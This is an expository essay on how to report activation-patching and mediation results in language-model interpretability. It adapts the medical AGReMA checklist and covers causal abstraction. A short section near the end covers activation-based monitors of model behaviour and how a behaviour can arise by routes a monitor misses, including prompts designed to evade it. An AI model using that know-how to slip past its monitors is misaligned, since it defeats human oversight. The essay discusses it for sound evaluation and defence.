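Medical researchers have a checklist for reporting mediation analyses called AGReMA, which Lee, Cashin and colleagues (2021) published in *A Guideline for Reporting Mediation Analyses of Randomized Trials and Observational Studies*. An overview of 54 systematic reviews had found that incomplete reporting made mediation studies hard to interpret, reproduce or combine. Nineteen experts rated possible items over three rounds, 15 people reviewed the list at an online meeting, and 21 methodologists and potential users tested it. The full checklist has 25 items, and a short form has nine for papers in which mediation is a secondary topic.

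### The medical guideline

Lee and colleagues ask authors to state whether they are testing for an indirect effect or estimating its size. Authors should also name the type of effect (natural, controlled, interventional or path-specific), because it determines the assumptions, method and interpretation. They should justify including or leaving out interaction terms, and report each effect with its scale and a standard error or confidence interval. They may add the proportion mediated, with an interval, as a descriptive summary, but should focus on the direct and indirect effects.

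One of the guideline's examples shows how little a percentage can convey. Intensive blood pressure treatment directly lowered the rate of cardiovascular events (hazard ratio 0.63) but raised it by causing low diastolic pressure (hazard ratio 1.12). On the logarithmic scale, where the two effects add up, they are −0.46 and 0.11, so the proportion mediated is −32%. The two hazard ratios show clearly that the treatment helps overall but does some harm through low diastolic pressure.

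The guideline is less clear about the distinction between pure and total effects. Its glossary defines the natural indirect effect in words that fit both. A more detailed example compares two sets of blood pressure values in patients who all receive the intensive treatment, so the effect it describes is a total indirect effect. If authors follow only the glossary, readers may not be able to tell which effect a study estimated.

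The guideline is voluntary, and *A New Tool for Reporting Mediation Analyses* (VanderWeele, Cashin and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an aid to reflection rather than a standard to impose on every paper. There is good evidence that reporting was poor before the guideline. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* (Rizzo, Cashin and colleagues, 2022) examined 50 studies published between 2017 and 2019. Eighteen gave a proportion mediated, but only two of those gave its precision. Seven of the 50 considered an interaction between exposure and mediator, and one referred to a protocol or registration.

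No study yet seems to have examined whether reporting has improved since. Some papers cite the guideline. One of them, the trial analysis *Effect of chiropractic care on low back pain for active-duty military members*, discloses that its analysis plan was written in advance but not published or registered.

### Advice on patching

Interpretability has no agreed checklist, only advice in individual papers. Some medical checklist items are unnecessary for a network because patching removes confounding between mediator and outcome, and researchers can record a component's activity exactly. In medicine, by contrast, a psychological scale with a reliability of 0.8 can make an indirect effect look about 20% too small, according to *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*.

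Researchers in both fields also recommend specifying what is being measured, which in patching includes the direction of the patch. They limit their conclusions to the population or prompts studied, and they distinguish exploration from confirmation. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompts that differ only slightly when searching for components, and a wide range of prompts when testing a proposed circuit.

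Both fields also consider the outcome scale important. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most, but they advise calculating several metrics and putting them in a table with one row per experiment. This resembles a multiverse analysis, in which statisticians repeat a study under many defensible choices to see how much the result depends on them.

The medical guideline makes reporting percentages optional, while Zhang and Nanda always divide the logit difference by the total effect. Neither of the two patching guides recommends confidence intervals or a method of averaging over prompts. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising and left the comparison with noising to later work. Vaidyanathan and colleagues have since made that comparison and recommend using the interaction as a diagnostic.

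Interpretability researchers have given more thought to replacement values, which have no exact counterpart in most medical studies. Miller and colleagues showed that a faithfulness score means little without a description of the ablation that produced it.

### A minimum report

The list below combines the rules from both fields. No source proposes the whole list, and the last column shows which items have no existing rule.

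| Item | Reason | Existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| The question, and the exact component or set patched | Restoring a behavior and disabling it call for different effects | Lee and colleagues |
| Clean and corrupted inputs, and the number of pairs | Patching detects only what differs between the inputs | Zhang and Nanda; Heimersheim and Nanda |
| Replacement value | Zeros, means and matched activity delete different information | Miller and colleagues |
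| Outcome scale | A change of scale can create, remove or reverse an interaction | Lee and colleagues; Heimersheim and Nanda |
| The four mean outcomes, in raw units | Readers can calculate every mean effect and its share from them | None |
| Pure indirect, pure direct, interaction and total effects, with intervals | Redundancy and dependence look alike in a single score | Intervals: Lee and colleagues; interaction: Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
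| Spread and signs across prompts | Opposite effects can cancel in an average | Partly: Miller and colleagues encourage checking the worst case |
| Order of averaging and dividing | It can change a percentage several-fold | None |

The first item includes the exact component because patching several components together can have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of neighboring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts. The peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone, depending on the size of the group. A reader who mistook a group's effect for that of its middle layer would greatly overestimate that layer's effect.

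The choice of inputs can determine which components researchers find. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the repeated name in indirect object sentences, they missed most of the three name mover heads. When they changed the first mention and the indirect object instead, they found all three with almost every variant of their method. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the induction head L5H5 second when they noised with ABC sentences, but it fell out of the top 26 when they swapped the names instead.

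Researchers who replace a pathway's activations with means or zeros should report the drop in the outcome as the effect of mean or zero ablation, because these replacements do not measure an indirect effect.

### When to add a percentage

The conditions that Rijnhart and colleagues set for reporting a proportion mediated need only small changes for patching. A percentage is reasonable only if:

- the mean total effect is at least four standard errors from zero, and large enough to matter;
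- the pure and total versions of the direct and indirect effects all have the same sign as the total effect;
- those signs also hold on most individual prompts.

The margin of four standard errors is a rule of thumb, chosen because extreme ratios almost never occur at that distance. The second condition keeps both the denoising share and the noising share between 0% and 100%. If the two shares differ noticeably, the report should give both and say how each was obtained. If any condition fails, it is better to report the effects without a percentage.

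### A model report

Here is a report for the mediator whose four outcomes are 0, 1, 2 and 4, with invented intervals and prompt counts:

> We measured how much head H contributes to the model's preference for the correct name, both alone and when the rest of the model works normally. We used 500 pairs of sentences, in which the clean sentence calls for the indirect object and the corrupted one uses the same template with three unrelated names. We replaced the head's output at every position with its output on the other sentence in the pair. The logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one averaged 0 (corrupted), 1 (denoised), 2 (noised) and 4 (clean).

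| Effect | Mean | 95% interval | Pairs with a positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure indirect | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 480 |
| Pure direct | 2.00 | 1.91 to 2.09 | 487 |
| Mediated interaction | 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.08 | 432 |
| Total | 4.00 | 3.90 to 4.10 | 500 |

> Restoring the head alone recovered 25% of the total effect (95% interval 24% to 26%). Corrupting it alone removed 50% (48% to 52%). We averaged the effects over pairs before computing the percentages. We computed the intervals by resampling pairs, and they apply only to these templates.

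A one-line version of the same result might be "Head H mediates 25% of the indirect object behavior." Someone who read only that line could easily make several mistakes:

- They would expect the model to lose a quarter of the effect without the head's clean activity, but it loses half.
- They would expect the rest of the model to produce 75% alone, but it produces 50%. The other 25% needs both.
- They would apply the figure to the whole behavior, including whatever makes the model predict a name at all. The experiment measured only the difference between indirect object and ABC sentences.
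- They would assume that the head always helps, although restoring it failed to help on 20 pairs.
- They would rank the head below one that another paper credits with 40%. If the 40% came from noising, the comparable figure for head H is 50%.

### Patterns and their readings

The four effects are most useful when read together. The examples are heads from the indirect object circuit, with the pure indirect effect first and the total indirect effect second.

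| Pattern | Likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Both indirect effects large and similar | The component contributes about the same amount whether the rest of the model is clean or corrupted | Individual prompts, since opposite interactions can cancel |
| Pure large, total small (L9H9: 2.575 and 0.294) | The component can produce the behavior, but the rest of the model covers for it or limits its contribution | Noise it together with possible backups |
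| Pure near zero, total large (L8H6: −0.021 and 1.214) | The component matters only in combination with others | Restore it with its likely partners, and try another corrupted prompt |
| Pure and total indirect effects of opposite signs (L9H6: 1.085 and −0.473) | The component helps in one context and hurts in the other | Report both contexts and no percentage |
| Indirect and direct effects of opposite signs | The component and its bypass work against each other | Report raw effects and no percentage |
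| Total effect near zero | The prompts barely differ in outcome, or large contributions cancel | Look at the raw effects on individual prompts |
| Both indirect effects near zero | The component is irrelevant, or it matters only as part of a group | Patch groups before ruling it out |

These interpretations are hypotheses to test in further experiments. For example, redundancy and active suppression by a later head can both produce the second pattern, and only patching several components can distinguish them.

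### Cost, rankings and intractability

Measuring both directions nearly doubles the number of runs in a search. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, denoising takes 146 runs per pair of prompts, including the clean and corrupted runs, and adding noising brings this to 290. A researcher with a fixed amount of compute can make up the difference by halving the number of prompts, which widens the confidence intervals by about 41%. For most purposes this is worthwhile, because testing more prompts in only one direction would give a more precise but still incomplete answer. In large models, researchers can first use a fast approximation in both directions, then run all the exact patches only for the components they intend to make claims about.

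Search methods also need a single number to rank components, but it doesn't have to be a percentage, because dividing every effect by the same positive total doesn't change the order. Someone who wants to disable components can rank them by total indirect effect. For a general search, ranking by the larger absolute value of the two indirect effects would keep both L9H9 and L8H6 near the top. Like any single-component score, it would still miss the inputs of a majority gate.

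The hardest objection, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge, is that only a full search over combinations of components is guaranteed to account for every interaction, and that such a search is intractable for current models. The minimum report requires much less, because measuring one interaction between a mediator and its entire bypass takes four runs, however large the model is. Researchers can also treat a whole circuit as one component. Doing this for the indirect object circuit revealed a large interaction with the other heads, but not which heads were responsible. Testing all pairs within the circuit would take another 325 patches per prompt, compared with about 67 million for all its subsets.

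### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests what a component does instead of how much it contributes. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied it to language models in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small program and matches each of its variables to part of the network. The researcher then copies activity from a run on one input into a run on another, as in ordinary patching, and checks whether the network gives the output that the program predicts.

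Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one component holds the sum of the first two. On the input 1, 2, 3 the network outputs 6. The researcher replaces the component's activity with its activity on another input:

| Other input | Output on that input | Predicted output after patching | Actual output after patching | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 3 | 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 12 | 100% |
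| 4, 5, 6 | 15 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 12 | 67% |
| 1, 2, 6 | 9 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 | 0% |

The hypothesis predicts every result correctly, while the recovery score ranges from 0% to 100% depending on which numbers change. The test can also reject a wrong hypothesis, since a component that held only the second number would have given 9 for the second input. Researchers often summarize such tests by the percentage of patches that produce the predicted output. This percentage measures the accuracy of the hypothesis's predictions, so 80% does not mean that the component carries 80% of the behavior.

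Causal scrubbing, a related method, tests what information each connection carries. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". The route that supposedly carries only "Nobel" receives activity from prompts with "Nobel" followed by a random word, and the route for "Peace" receives activity from prompts with a random word followed by "Peace". If the model still predicts "Prize", neither route needs any information beyond what the hypothesis assigns to it.

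Causal abstraction supports claims about mechanism better than a share does, but it requires a specific hypothesis, which researchers often lack at the start. It also has some of the same problems as patching. If two components hold the same sum and either is enough to produce the answer, replacing one may change nothing, and the test will then reject a correct hypothesis about what that component holds. A component that holds only the first number would also pass as holding the sum if the second number never changed across the test inputs. And as Makelov and colleagues found, a search for a matching direction can find one that controls the answer but the model does not normally use.

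### Removing, monitoring and explaining

To decide whether to remove a component, researchers should test the removal itself. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* describes a city's campaign that prevents burns partly by persuading people to turn down their water heaters. If a new law will cap the temperature anyway, the city needs to know how many burns the campaign would still prevent under the cap. This is a controlled direct effect, and the proportion mediated by past temperature changes does not measure it.

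Deleting a head likewise sets its output to zero, whatever the prompt. In the earlier example, zeroing the mediator lowered the clean outcome from 4 to 1, while noising lowered it only to 2. An engineer who relied on the noising result would expect a drop of 2 and get a drop of 3. The engineer also needs the change in accuracy, the worst results on individual prompts and the effect on other tasks. If the purpose is to eliminate a harmful behavior, even a drop of 3 is not enough, because a preference of 1 remains.

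A monitor reads a component's activity and raises an alarm when a behavior seems likely. The pure direct effect is the most informative of the four effects for a monitor, because it measures how much of the behavior can occur while the component keeps its corrupted value. In the invented example, it is half of the total effect, so a monitor on that head might miss the behavior when it arises by another route. A small pure indirect effect suggests a risk of false alarms, because the component can have its clean value without producing the behavior. But a monitor only has to detect the behavior, and a component can carry a useful signal without affecting the outcome. Patching can therefore suggest where to put a monitor, but deploying it requires measuring how often it misses the behavior or raises false alarms on realistic prompts, including prompts designed to evade it.

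A claim to have found the mechanism needs the most evidence. High shares for single components are not enough, even with narrow intervals. The report should include the effects of removing the circuit and, separately, of removing everything else, both measured on new prompts that vary everything the hypothesis mentions. It should also state the circuit's size. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it more impressive to recover 80% of performance with 1% of the components than 90% with 10%.

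The proposed connections need their own test. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, component A might affect the output only through B, or it might act directly while B amplifies its signal. Patching whole components gives the same result in both cases, and only path patching distinguishes them. A test of what each component computes, such as causal abstraction, is then needed to confirm its role. By this standard, the indirect object circuit is strong evidence about how GPT-2 small chooses a name, but not the complete mechanism, because heads outside it also contribute.
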